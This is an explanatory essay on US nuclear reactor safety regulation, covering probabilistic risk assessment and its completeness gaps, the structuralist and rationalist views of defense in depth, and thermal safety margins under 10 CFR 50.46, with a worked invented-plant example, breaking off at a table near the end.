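# Defense in depth and safety margins as protection against what risk models leave out

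## What a risk model leaves out

Defense in depth and safety margins are two principles of nuclear safety engineering. Defense in depth means putting successive layers of protection between a hazard and the public, so that safety does not depend on any single layer. A safety margin is the gap engineers keep between the conditions they expect or permit and the point at which something fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, requires both. It also makes heavy use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model in which analysts list accident scenarios and estimate the frequency and consequences of each.

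The owner of a reactor whose PRA estimates a very low risk can reasonably ask why the plant still needs so many layers of protection and so much spare capacity. A large part of the NRC's answer is that no PRA includes every way an accident can happen. People who work on AI governance face a similar question, now that developers and governments have begun to put numbers on the risks of AI systems. Judging the NRC's answer requires knowing something about how a PRA's estimate is calculated.

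### How analysts arrive at the number

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) splits the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts building a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) work through all three.

Take an invented reactor with conveniently round figures. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel goes on producing heat, so something has to keep water moving over the core, and most pumps need electricity. Suppose the plant loses its connection to the power grid once in ten years on average. Analysts call this an initiating event, and its frequency here is 0.1 per year. Two safety systems stand ready for it. Diesel generators should start up and run the electric pumps. If they don't, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam should take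 over. Say the diesels fail 2 times in every 100 demands and the steam-driven pump fails once in 100. The core overheats only if both fail:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002 per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The diagram that branches on whether each system works or fails is called an event tree. Its failure probabilities come from fault trees, diagrams that break each system down into parts. Perhaps the plant has two diesel generators that each fail to start one time in ten, so both fail one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They share a fuel supply, which also fails one time in a hundred. The plant loses diesel power if both generators fail or the fuel supply fails, so the probability of losing it is roughly the 0.02 above.

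The multiplication is valid only if the 0.01 for the steam-driven pump is the chance that it fails given that the diesels already have. If a single cause can disable both, multiplying their separate failure rates gives far too low a figure, unless analysts have thought of that cause and included it in the model.

Other initiating events get the same treatment, and analysts then add up the results. With a second scenario, the invented plant looks like this:

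| Initiating event | Frequency per year | First system fails | Second system fails | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.1 | 0.02 (diesel generators) | 0.01 (steam-driven pump) | 0.00002 |
| Leak in a cooling pipe | 0.01 | 0.02 (main injection pumps) | 0.05 (backup injection) | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | | 0.00003 |

A real PRA has the same structure with many more rows. The total is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. For the invented plant it is 3 × 10⁻⁵, about one accident in 33,000 years of operation. The white paper defines CDF more technically as the frequency of the combinations of initiating events, hardware failures and human errors that uncover the core with no prospect of covering it again soon.

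Core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, because the reactor is inside a strong, nearly leak-tight building called the containment. Analysts therefore also estimate the large early release frequency (LERF), the number of accidents per reactor per year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. If the invented plant's containment failed early in one out of ten core-damage accidents, its LERF would be 3 × 10⁻⁶.

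Reactor owners follow the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) when they want to change the terms of their license. Unless an increase in risk is very small, the agency will consider it only at plants whose total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and whose total LERF is below 10⁻⁵. CDF stands in for a neighbor's risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and LERF for the risk of dying soon after it. The invented plant meets both limits.

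### What the error bars cover

None of the inputs is known exactly. Serious failures are rare, so there is little data, and analysts express the uncertainty by giving each input a range of values with probabilities attached. Software then draws from all those ranges many times and produces a spread of results. Suppose the diesels' failure probability could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04 and the steam-driven pump's from 0.005 to 0.02. The invented plant's CDF is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with both at their lowest values and 9 × 10⁻⁵ with both at their highest, which is still under 10⁻⁴.

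The model omits a fire in the room where grid power enters the plant. Such a fire breaks out once in a thousand years on average and cuts the grid supply. One time in ten, its smoke also ruins the controls of both the diesels and the steam-driven pump, which adds 10⁻⁴ per year to the core damage frequency (CDF). The plant's true CDF is therefore 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, more than four times the estimate and well outside the range from best to worst.

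The printed result doesn't show this. A scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the sum or to the width of the range, as if it were impossible. The NRC acknowledges that these ranges express the analyst's belief "conditional on the underlying model being correct." The agency compares the mean of the distribution with its guidelines, so doubt about a failure rate can change the figure it compares, but the missing fire has no effect on it.

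The NRC calls this third kind of doubt completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the true risk that arises from scenarios or effects the model omits. The NRC distinguishes it from parameter uncertainty, such as doubt about the diesels' failure rate, and model uncertainty, such as doubt about which of several descriptions of a failing pump seal is right. Analysts can deal with model uncertainty by rerunning the calculation with an alternative description and seeing whether the decision changes. They cannot do this for completeness uncertainty because they have no alternative to run. In its 2018 guide, the agency judges that the size of an unanalyzed contribution is difficult, if not impossible, to determine.

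Not every PRA understates the risk, because analysts also leave out things that would lower the estimate. They may, for instance, give no credit to the main feedwater system, which supplies the plant's water in normal operation, even though it might well be running in an emergency. The pessimistic assumptions that analysts use to save effort on minor scenarios also push the estimate up. Analysts know about the feedwater system and could add it to the model, which they can't do with a hazard they haven't thought of.

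### Known gaps and unknown ones

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) separates the gaps analysts know about from those they do not. The agency still listed the 2017 revision as its latest in August 2026.

Analysts know about some of the gaps in a risk model. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have skipped the periods when the reactor is shut down. They may also leave out fires started by earthquakes because money is short and they judge such fires too unlikely to include. They leave out other risks because there is no accepted method for modelling them, and the NRC gives ageing equipment and organizational factors as examples.

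The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisory body on reactor safety, found that the fire models in use at the time left out smoke damage. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), it called this the omission of a potentially significant effect. To estimate fire risk, analysts took the rate of fires from experience, then multiplied it by their own estimates of what fraction would be large enough to do damage and what fraction would start where the cables of redundant systems run close together. The committee thought this method highly subjective.

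Once analysts know of a gap, they can try a bounding analysis, in which they assume the worst and check whether it matters. In the invented plant, they would assume that *every* fire in the electrical room disables both systems. That gives a frequency of 10⁻³ per year, which is far too high to ignore, so the analysts have to model the smoke properly or the owner has to do something about it. If fires in that room happened only once in ten million years, the same crude assumption would show that the gap didn't matter. For smoke, the advisory committee suggested skipping the calculation and requiring barriers that limit its spread and protect sensitive equipment. It added that regulators would have to prescribe the barriers because nobody could quantify what they achieve.

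Organizational performance is harder to account for. A badly run plant is more dangerous than a well-run one, but in 2018 the NRC still wrote that the effect on a plant's risk "cannot now be explicitly assessed." The effect is also hard to bound, because it changes the numbers in several existing rows at once instead of adding a separate scenario that analysts could put in a new row. If poor maintenance at the invented plant made both the diesels and the steam-driven pump fail three times as often, the first row alone would rise ninefold, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Failure rates drawn from industry records presumably reflect average maintenance, so they may understate the risk at a plant where maintenance is getting worse.

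A bounding analysis is useless for gaps that nobody has thought of, because there is nothing to bound. The NRC states this limit in its uncertainty guidance and leaves unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins. J. N. Sorensen, senior fellow of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and three of its members gave a clear example of such a gap in a paper that the committee attached to its letter. In an interfacing-systems loss of coolant, high-pressure water from the reactor gets into connected low-pressure piping and can escape outside the containment. Regulators had missed this type of accident until analysts began doing PRAs.

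In that example, the PRA filled a gap left by the older style of safety analysis. Any list of accidents can be too short, including the lists that engineers drew up by judgment. But a PRA also produces a single total, which looks more complete than a list.

### Using the number without letting it decide

The older style of analysis is deterministic. Regulators assume that certain bad events will happen (the "design basis events") and require a plant to have systems that can deal with them. Regulators give some weight to likelihood when they choose the events, but they do not calculate it, so the NRC counts a deterministic analysis as explicitly addressing only two of its three questions about risk. A deterministic requirement therefore applies whatever the estimated probability of the event it guards against. For example, the owner of the invented plant would have to build a containment even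 if the calculated CDF were a thousand times lower.

At the other extreme, a risk-based decision depends only on the risk estimate. Suppose the owner asks to take the steam-driven pump out of service more often for repairs, which would raise its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.012. The calculated CDF would rise by 4 × 10⁻⁶, to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. Because the increase is small and the calculated total is under 10⁻⁴, a regulator who looked only at these numbers would approve the change, even though the total with smoke included was already above 10⁻⁴ before the request.

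In the *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), the NRC's commissioners declined to endorse risk-based decisions because these would rely on risk assessments more heavily than was practicable for reactors. The only uncertainty they cited as a reason was the completeness of the assessments. They did allow the use of probability calculations to show that a plant meets particular criteria, such as limits on radiation dose. Commissioner McGaffigan had wanted to go further. In his marked-up draft, he called incompleteness the principal weakness of probabilistic risk assessment and credited the traditional rules with routinely prompting the question "what if we are wrong." He also wrote that the traditional system's main weakness was its inability to identify which equipment matters most for risk. Neither passage appeared in the final text.

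The commissioners adopted the risk-informed decision, in which the risk estimate is one input beside defense in depth, safety margins and other requirements. For the pump request, a risk-informed regulator would consider the 4 × 10⁻⁶ figure and also ask whether the plant still had enough independent ways to cool the core, which falls under one of the five principles in the 2018 guide. This regulator knows no more about the smoke than the risk-based one does, but might still have grounds to refuse the request.

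### The layers came before the numbers

Regulators adopted defense in depth before they had risk models, so they did not design it to fill gaps in those models. Sorensen and his colleagues date its beginnings to the 1950s. In 1967 Clifford Beck, a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, described three lines of defense to the congressional committee on atomic energy. Good design, construction and operation would keep accidents from starting, safety systems would stop mishaps from growing into major accidents, and further systems would confine the radioactivity if the others failed. Engineering margins date from the same period. The NRC acknowledged in 1999 that most of its regulations rested on experience, testing and expert judgment, without quantitative estimates of risk.

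Such estimates arrived in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents. In August 1995, the Commission issued a policy statement calling for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters," as far as the methods and data would support it, and in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and supported defense in depth. The Commission wanted PRA to help remove unnecessary conservatism from the rules and to support new requirements where it showed a need for them. Existing rules would stay in force until the agency revised them. The Commission also wanted the analyses to be realistic and their data open to public review. Sorensen and his colleagues read the policy as making PRA subsidiary to defense in depth.

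Once probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) produced numerical estimates of risk, defense in depth gained a justification that nobody could have given in 1967. The NRC's 2018 guide values it particularly as a way to account for unknown failure mechanisms, which appear in neither the PRA nor the traditional engineering analyses. In 1999, the Commission's own advisers were already disagreeing about whether this was the whole reason for having layers of protection or whether the layers were a basic requirement that needed no such justification.

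## Defense in depth and the two reasons given for it

The advisers who disagreed in 1999 about why a reactor needs layers of protection shared a definition of defense in depth. In that year's white paper, the NRC's commissioners defined it as the use of "successive compensatory measures" to prevent accidents, or to limit the damage after a malfunction, accident or natural event. "Compensatory" means that each measure makes up for the failure of the one before it. The commissioners added that safety must not depend wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. A layer can therefore be a steel wall, a maintenance schedule or an evacuation plan.

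In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) reviewed about sixty years of documents, most of them from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and listed only six that define the term instead of just discussing it. The six definitions differ slightly. In a 2007 proposal, for instance, the NRC staff counted safety margins among the measures, which the commissioners had not done. Drouin and colleagues also noticed an ambiguity with practical consequences. If a plant has two emergency generators and needs only one, the NRC's definitions allow them to be counted as either two layers or one layer with a spare.

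### Lines of defense and physical barriers

The idea comes from warfare. An army that holds several lines, one behind another, can lose the front line and still slow the attacker down. In reactor safety, Sorensen and his colleagues found people using the term in two senses. In one of them, the layers are lines of defense, meaning jobs that the plant and its staff must do in turn:

| Line of defense | Purpose | Examples |
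|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep accidents from starting | Sound materials, inspections, trained staff |
| Stop | Keep a mishap from damaging the core | Shutdown devices, emergency power, emergency cooling |
| Contain | Keep radioactivity inside the plant | Containment building, water sprays, filters |
| Protect the public | Limit the harm if radioactivity escapes | Remote sites, evacuation, potassium iodide tablets |

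Clifford Beck's 1967 list had only the first three rows. Drouin and colleagues found versions with two to five lines of defense. Even the versions with three lines differ, since some end with equipment inside the plant and others with emergency planning for people living nearby.

In the other sense, the layers are physical barriers between radioactive material and people. The usual three are the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment. Beck counted the ceramic fuel as a fourth because it retains most of the radioactive material, according to the NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*. One list in the 2016 review reaches seven by adding distance, such as the restricted area around the plant and the space between the plant and the nearest large town.

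Counting barriers can make a plant look better protected than it is. In *A Risk Informed Defense-in-Depth Framework For Existing and Advanced Reactors*, Fleming and Silady called it misleading to list the fuel and the coolant system as separate, independent barriers. An accident bad enough to damage the core has nearly always also opened a way out of the coolant system, through a broken pipe, a relief valve or heat damage. That happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a relief valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed. By the end of the accident, 47% of the core's cesium and iodine was in the reactor building, and only 3% was in the parts of the coolant system outside the reactor vessel. The containment prevented a significant release, and the coolant system contributed little.

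### Redundancy, independence and diversity

A second layer helps only to the extent that it can work when the first has failed. Engineers name three properties that make this likely, and the invented plant's emergency power supply illustrates each one.

Redundancy is having more equipment than the job requires. The plant's two diesel generators are redundant because either can run the pumps alone. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much care goes into that engine.

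Independence means that the failure of one piece of equipment doesn't make the failure of another more likely. The two generators aren't independent because they share a fuel supply. If the owner gave each generator its own equally reliable supply, each generator with its supply would fail about 11 times in 100, and the chance of losing diesel power would fall from 0.02 to about 0.012.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. Separate fuel tanks don't help if both contain fuel from the same contaminated delivery. The steam-driven pump needs neither diesel fuel nor a generator, so bad fuel can't stop it.

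Regulators require a minimum of redundancy through the single-failure criterion. Designers must show that the safety system would still do its job if any one of its components failed during any accident the plant is required to withstand. The invented plant's generators fail this test because one blocked fuel line stops both. To pass, the owner would have to install a second, separate fuel supply, whatever the PRA estimated.

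The criterion is crude because it doesn't account for how reliable each component is. A pair of generators that each fail one time in ten passes as easily as a pair that each fail one time in a thousand. It also requires designers to assume only one failure, so it offers little protection against common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several protections at once. Fleming and Silady write that operating experience includes hundreds of such failures in redundant safety systems.

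### Structuralists and rationalists

Sorensen wrote the 1999 paper with George Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers. The four worried that arbitrary appeals to defense in depth might waste the benefits of PRA, but also that PRA might undermine defense in depth. They sorted their colleagues' opinions into two schools, which they called structuralist and rationalist.

To a structuralist, defense in depth is a basic requirement, and the PRA only measures how well a plant meets it. Structuralists decide which layers a plant needs by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" If the grid fails, the plant needs diesel generators. If they fail, it needs the steam-driven pump. If the pump fails too, the core overheats, so the plant needs a containment, and because the containment might leak, the neighbors need an evacuation plan. The federal regulations contain the accumulated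 answers, and a plant that complies with them has enough layers by definition. Regulators also insist on a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so a containment and an emergency plan are compulsory however unlikely they are to be needed.

US reactors seem to have developed in much this way. Fleming and Silady point out that two early plants, Dresden 1 and Indian Point 1, originally had no emergency core cooling systems or on-site emergency power. Regulators later required both.

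A rationalist regards defense in depth as the set of provisions that make up for uncertainty and gaps in the risk analysis, and wants only as much of it as that purpose requires. The work has three steps:

1. Set numerical criteria, such as a CDF below 10⁻⁴ and a LERF below 10⁻⁵.
2. Analyze the plant with a PRA to establish that it meets them.
3. Examine what remains uncertain, above all what the model leaves out, and decide which extra protections would compensate.

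Rationalists use engineering judgment as well, but only after the calculations have gone as far as they can. Structuralists start with it.

In its letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards tried to quantify the last step by proposing a limit on uncertainty itself. The invented plant has an estimated LERF of 3 × 10⁻⁶, well below the guideline. But suppose its analysts can't tell whether the containment would fail early in one core-damage accident out of ten or in three. With the CDF at the top of its range, 9 × 10⁻⁵, the LERF could be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the LERF's range were wider than the regulators' limit, the owner would have to strengthen the containment or lower the estimate further. The committee would allow more uncertainty at a plant whose estimate was further below the guideline.

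The proposal's weakness, which the committee partly admitted, is that regulators can apply a numerical limit only to uncertainty that somebody has calculated. The committee suggested making the limit strict enough to leave room for the rest, but somebody would have to guess how much room to leave. No such limit would account for the fire missing from the invented plant's risk model.

Sorensen and his colleagues conceded that neither school has a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough layers, a complaint critics of defense in depth have often made. They also thought the schools did not generally conflict. In practice, a structuralist and a rationalist would ask for much of the same equipment.

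### A reactor that meets its goals without a containment

The disagreement is clearest for a plant that meets every numerical goal but has no containment. The committee acknowledged in its letter that a consistent rationalist could conceivably accept such a plant.

If the invented plant had no containment but had a third way to cool the core, one that failed one time in ten when the other two systems had already failed, its calculated CDF would fall from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Every core-damage accident would then count as a large early release, so the calculated LERF would also be 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same as before, and the plant would presumably cost less to build.

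A structuralist would ask what happens if all three cooling systems fail. Suppose the smoke from the fire in the earlier example ruins the controls of the third system along with the other two, which adds 10⁻⁴ per year to the CDF of either design. The plant without a containment then has large releases at a rate of about 10⁻⁴ per year. The original plant has them at a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, provided that the smoke doesn't affect the containment. The estimates for the two designs were identical, but the true rates differ by a factor of about eight.

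If the analysts had instead missed a leak that carries reactor water outside the containment, the containment would be nearly useless, but a third cooling system might still save the core. Fleming and Silady report that the calculated chance of containment failure approaches 100% in accidents of this type. A containment is valuable because it works differently from the cooling systems, so many of the things that disable them don't affect it.

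None of this proves the rationalist wrong. A careful rationalist would go on to the third step and consider what the PRA omits, and might well decide that a containment was the best remedy. The difference is that under the rationalist approach somebody has to show that the plant needs a containment, while a structuralist requires one from the start, even if the estimated risk is low.

Regulators faced this choice in the late 1980s, when the US Department of Energy backed three reactor designs whose sponsors argued that neither a conventional containment nor an emergency plan for the surrounding area was necessary. One was the modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, developed in a joint government and industry program according to the ACRS's *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Modular High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor* (1988). Its designers relied on fuel particles that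 hold on to their radioactive contents even at abnormally high temperatures. The ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee, called the protective features of the three designs impressive but warned that one could imagine accidents that would challenge them.

Supporters of gas-cooled reactors thought that critics were judging them as if they were water-cooled. GCRA (1989), an industry group that promoted them, objected that most of what engineers had recently learned about severe accidents was specific to water-cooled plants. Fleming and Silady later made a similar point. A water-cooled reactor that loses its coolant will overheat unless something replaces the water, but many gas-cooled designs don't need to keep their coolant to protect the fuel. Their fuel normally runs hotter than the temperature at which the metal in a water-cooled core starts to react severely with water.

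These are good reasons to think core damage is much less likely in an MHTGR. They don't answer the structuralist's question, because the case for the design still depends heavily on the fuel particles. Each of the many particles has its own small barrier, but the same factory process makes them all, and a defect in that process could affect a large share of them.

### Whether certainty would remove the need for layers

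In January 2000, the reactor committee (ACRS) and the NRC's advisory committee on nuclear waste (ACNW) held a two-day joint meeting on defense in depth. The transcript of the second day, *ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting, January 14, 2000* (NRC, 2000), shows that two of the four men who wrote the 1999 paper disagreed about its central question.

Apostolakis described a thought experiment he had put to Gary Holahan of the NRC's staff. He asked whether Holahan would still want a containment if everybody were certain that a reactor's core would be damaged only if somebody threw six dice and they all came up six. Holahan replied that with seven dice he would not. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance of seven is 1 in 279,936, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. At one throw a year, these figures fall on either side of the 10⁻⁵ guideline for LERF, though Holahan may not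 have had that in mind. Apostolakis concluded that regulators want layers because they are unsure of the odds, and that they would stop wanting them if the odds were known and low enough.

Kress disagreed. He argued that society values preventing accidents, stopping those that start, limiting the harm from those that continue, and having some means of self-protection as a last resort. He thought engineers should provide the layers for that reason, and that better control of uncertainty is a byproduct. He said he would want prevention and mitigation even if the uncertainty were very small.

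Robert Budnitz, an invited expert, gave another reason. Engineers had made confident promises, and the public had learned to mistrust them. People outside the profession can understand a containment, so it might be worth building even if the specialists had convinced themselves that it was unnecessary. Apostolakis replied that the public's mistrust was itself a form of uncertainty. Nobody demands defense in depth from airliners, he said, and Budnitz agreed that this was because there are data on airliners. But airliners have more than one engine and several sets of flight controls, so their good record is partly due to redundancy, which weakens the example.

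The dice example separates the two reasons for having layers. If Apostolakis is right, a plant where a roll of seven dice decided whether there was an accident could do without a containment, and if Kress is right, it should have one anyway. But nobody knows a real reactor's odds the way we know the odds of dice, so both men had grounds to want the layers in any real plant.

Other speakers pointed out that uncertainty can't be the whole reason, since the size of the possible harm matters too. Many smoke detectors contain a little radioactive material, but nobody thinks they need five barriers. Budnitz made the same point about a burial ground for low-level waste. Even someone who knew little about how the site would perform could put an upper limit on the harm, and that limit would be small compared with the harm from a reactor accident.

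In May 2000, the two committees, ACNW and ACRS, sent the Commission a joint letter, *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (NMSS is the NRC office responsible for nuclear materials). They wrote that regulators invoke defense in depth "primarily" because risk assessments contain unquantified uncertainty. Apostolakis had suggested the word "primarily" in January to win over his colleagues. The committees also advised the agency to adjust the layers to the risk of the activity, what each layer contributes, and the need to build trust. They thought that how good each layer should be was largely a value judgment and therefore a matter of policy.

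### Smoke

Smoke from fires is an easier case because both schools reach the same conclusion. The fire models omit smoke, and the third step is meant to fill such gaps, so a rationalist can support the smoke barriers that the committee wanted to prescribe. The models also rely on guesswork about where fires start, and the committee similarly proposed strict controls and regular inspections near the cables of redundant systems.

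A structuralist would support the barriers too. The NRC's fire rules already call for layers of defense: preventing fires, detecting and putting out those that start, and protecting the equipment that shuts the plant down. A structuralist who asks what happens if the firefighters arrive too late would naturally put a wall between the two sets of controls, but would make it smoke-tight only if someone remembered that smoke can damage electronics.

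The schools would disagree later. Suppose tests at the invented plant showed that, without the barrier, smoke would ruin both sets of controls in only one fire out of 10,000. At one fire per thousand years, removing the barrier would add 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF, about a three-hundredth of the existing total. A rationalist would then let the owner remove it, whereas a structuralist might insist on keeping it.

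Everyone on the committee knew that smoke was a gap. But when nobody has thought of an effect, a rationalist has no particular uncertainty to compensate for and can only add protections that would help in many kinds of accident. Those protections would probably look a lot like the structuralist's layers.

### The compromise and what became of it

Sorensen and his colleagues proposed using both views at different levels. At the top, regulators would be structuralists. They would set separate goals for preventing core damage and for limiting releases, so that an owner couldn't replace all mitigation with more prevention. The committee wrote in its letter that some minimum of defense in depth would remain compulsory at that level. Further down, regulators would be rationalists and would require extra protection only where the PRA was uncertain. For anything the PRA didn't model, such as smoke,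 they would prescribe protections in the traditional way. Sorensen and his colleagues left the location of the boundary as a policy question. Regulators could, for instance, also set goals for how often initiating events occur or how often a safety system is out of service.

This would mean that the owner of the invented plant could not replace the containment with a third cooling system, whatever the calculated LERF. Whether the plant needed a third diesel generator would depend on the PRA.

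The paper presents this arrangement as temporary and expresses little doubt that the rationalist view will eventually provide the strongest theoretical foundation. It proposes that defense in depth should shift to supporting the risk analysis once PRA models can deal adequately with most of the phenomena that matter. It is hard to see how anyone would know when the models cover "most" of them, because analysts can count the phenomena they have modeled but not the ones they have missed.

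Drouin and colleagues found from the NRC documents they collected that the agency's approach was strictly structuralist for roughly the first thirty years, and that risk results became part of it only from the mid-1990s. When these documents explain why reactors need defense in depth, they nearly always cite uncertainty, which is the rationalist's reason. They describe defense in depth as successive layers for both prevention and mitigation, as a structuralist would expect. Most do not address how much is enough, and the few that do rely mainly on risk estimates.

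Both views also appear in the NRC's guide for license changes. In the 2011 edition, the agency's staff asked for independent barriers and a reasonable balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. They also wanted redundancy and diversity in proportion to the uncertainties and to the expected frequency and consequences of challenges to the plant's systems, which is how a rationalist would decide how much to require. Practice at existing plants is therefore closer to the 1999 compromise than to either pure view.

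For reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, the NRC has moved some way toward the rationalists. Its staff raised the question of containment for these reactors with the commissioners in 1993 and again in 2003. GAIN, a Department of Energy initiative that helps reactor developers, described it as a policy question that had been open for more than 25 years. The staff proposed an answer in the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018), and the commissioners approved it that December. A developer may now rely on a "functional containment." *NRC Issues Paper to Commission on “Functional Containment” Concept*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, quotes the definition as "a barrier, or a set of barriers taken together" that effectively limits the movement of radioactive material into the environment. Good fuel particles could be a large part of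 that set.

The advisory committee wanted more of the structuralist view in the new policy and recommended that a functional containment include several barriers, different in kind and as independent of each other as possible. The NRC's staff replied that they would take up diversity and defense in depth in other work, including a joint project with the industry. That project led to a licensing method for new designs, which the NRC has endorsed. According to NEI (2021), the industry's trade association, applicants who follow the method choose the events the design must handle, classify equipment by its importance to safety, and then determine whether their defense in depth is adequate.

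## Safety margins and what they protect against

A safety margin is spare capacity within a single layer of protection, separate from the backup that other layers provide. It keeps a pipe or a fuel rod intact when conditions are worse than engineers expected. Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin for Decision-Making Purposes*, treat margins as an input to defense in depth, since a layer with more spare capacity is stronger. Unlike a count of layers, a margin is measured in physical units such as degrees or inches.

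### Three points on one scale

Engineers define a margin on a quantity that rises as an accident gets worse. They mark three values on that scale: the value they expect in the accident, the limit regulators allow, and the value at which the part fails. (Some AI developers do something similar when they keep a "buffer" below the level of capability they consider dangerous.)

The safety margin for reactor fuel is usually measured in temperature. Uranium pellets sit inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up until the emergency pumps cover the core with water again. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also makes the metal brittle, so a hot rod may shatter when cold water reaches it.

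The federal regulation on emergency core cooling, 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR), sets the limits for this accident. The owner must show by calculation that the cladding would never get hotter than 2,200 °F. Oxidation may use up no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it. The calculations must cover pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water flowing out of both ends.

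Suppose that analysts at the invented plant expect the cladding to peak at 1,600 °F after the worst break, and that the cladding would actually fail at 2,600 °F. The full margin is 1,000 °F, with 600 °F below the 2,200 °F limit and 400 °F above it. The owner can use some of the margin below the limit, such as by running the reactor at higher power, but the NRC will check that enough remains before it changes the license. The owner may not use the margin above the limit, which protects against errors in the calculation.

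Real plants can be much closer to the limit. In 2007 the safety analysis for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona gave a peak of 2,110 °F for the worst break, 90 °F below the limit.

The failure point is the hardest of the three to pin down. Cladding doesn't fail at one fixed temperature, because its strength depends on how long it stays hot and how years of service have changed it. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had found previously unknown ways for cladding to become brittle. The margin had therefore been smaller than engineers thought. The commissioners sent the draft final rule back to their staff in April 2024, and the 2,200 °F limit still stands.

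### Two ways to show that the limit is met

The older way is to calculate with pessimistic assumptions prescribed in Appendix K to the NRC's reactor regulations. Analysts must assume, for example, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 industry standard predicted, and that the reactor was running slightly above its licensed power when the pipe broke. They must calculate the reaction between zirconium and steam with an equation that Baker and Just published in 1962. The result for each pipe break is a single temperature, which analysts compare with 2,200 °F.

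This method is simple to check, but nobody can say how likely the calculated temperature is. Each assumption is supposed to push the temperature up, and the total effect might be 200 °F or 600 °F. How pessimistic the assumptions are also depends on the experiments behind them. Mark Edward Leyse, who petitioned the NRC twice, argued that tests on whole bundles of fuel rods cast doubt on parts of these rules. The NRC denied both petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

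Since 1988, owners have been allowed to use a realistic calculation if they state its uncertainty. The regulation requires only "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. In practice, the industry and the NRC use the 95/95 standard, which requires the owner to have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results are below the limit.

Analysts can show this with 59 computer runs rather than thousands. As in a PRA, they draw the uncertain inputs for each run, such as the heat from the fuel and the flow from the pumps, at random from their ranges. Each run gives one peak temperature, and the analysts report the highest of the 59.

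The number 59 comes from a short argument that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Consider the hottest 5% of all the results the program could produce. Any one run has a 0.95 chance of missing that group. The chance that all 59 runs miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, which is about 0.05, so the chance that at least one run lands in it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

With 59 runs, the owner can be 95% confident that at least one lands in the hottest 5% of possible results, which would make the highest peak at least as hot as the other 95%. With 58 runs the confidence would be 94.9%, just short. The method works for any shape of distribution and any number of uncertain inputs, but it covers only one output. The same assurance for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together would take 124 runs with its usual extension.

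The 59 runs must be a single sample, reported honestly. A set of 59 has about a 5% chance of missing the hottest results altogether. An owner who ran three sets and reported only the one with the lowest peak would raise that chance to about 14%.

Suppose the highest of the invented plant's 59 peaks is 1,950 °F, while the Appendix K calculation gives 2,150 °F. By switching methods, the owner gains 200 °F of room under the limit without changing the plant. If the owner uses that room to produce more power, the fuel will actually get hotter in an accident.

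Whether this reduces safety depends on what the old pessimism protected against. The 200 °F may have been unnecessary, and a realistic calculation at least shows the owner and the regulator which accidents come closest to the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July 2026 that the agency's latest proposed rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism," according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). But pessimism that isn't needed for the uncertainties analysts know about may still protect against mistakes they don't know about. If the computer program calculates every peak 150 °F too low, all 59 runs have the same error, and another thousand runs wouldn't reveal it.

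### Errors that a margin absorbs

A margin protects against loads larger than engineers foresaw, materials weaker than they assumed, and errors in their calculations. Suppose the invented plant has all three problems. The pumps deliver less water than anyone thought possible, which raises the peak temperature by 200 °F. The program's error adds another 150 °F. The cladding came from a poor batch and fails at 2,400 °F instead of 2,600 °F.

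| | Expected accident | Highest of the 59 runs |
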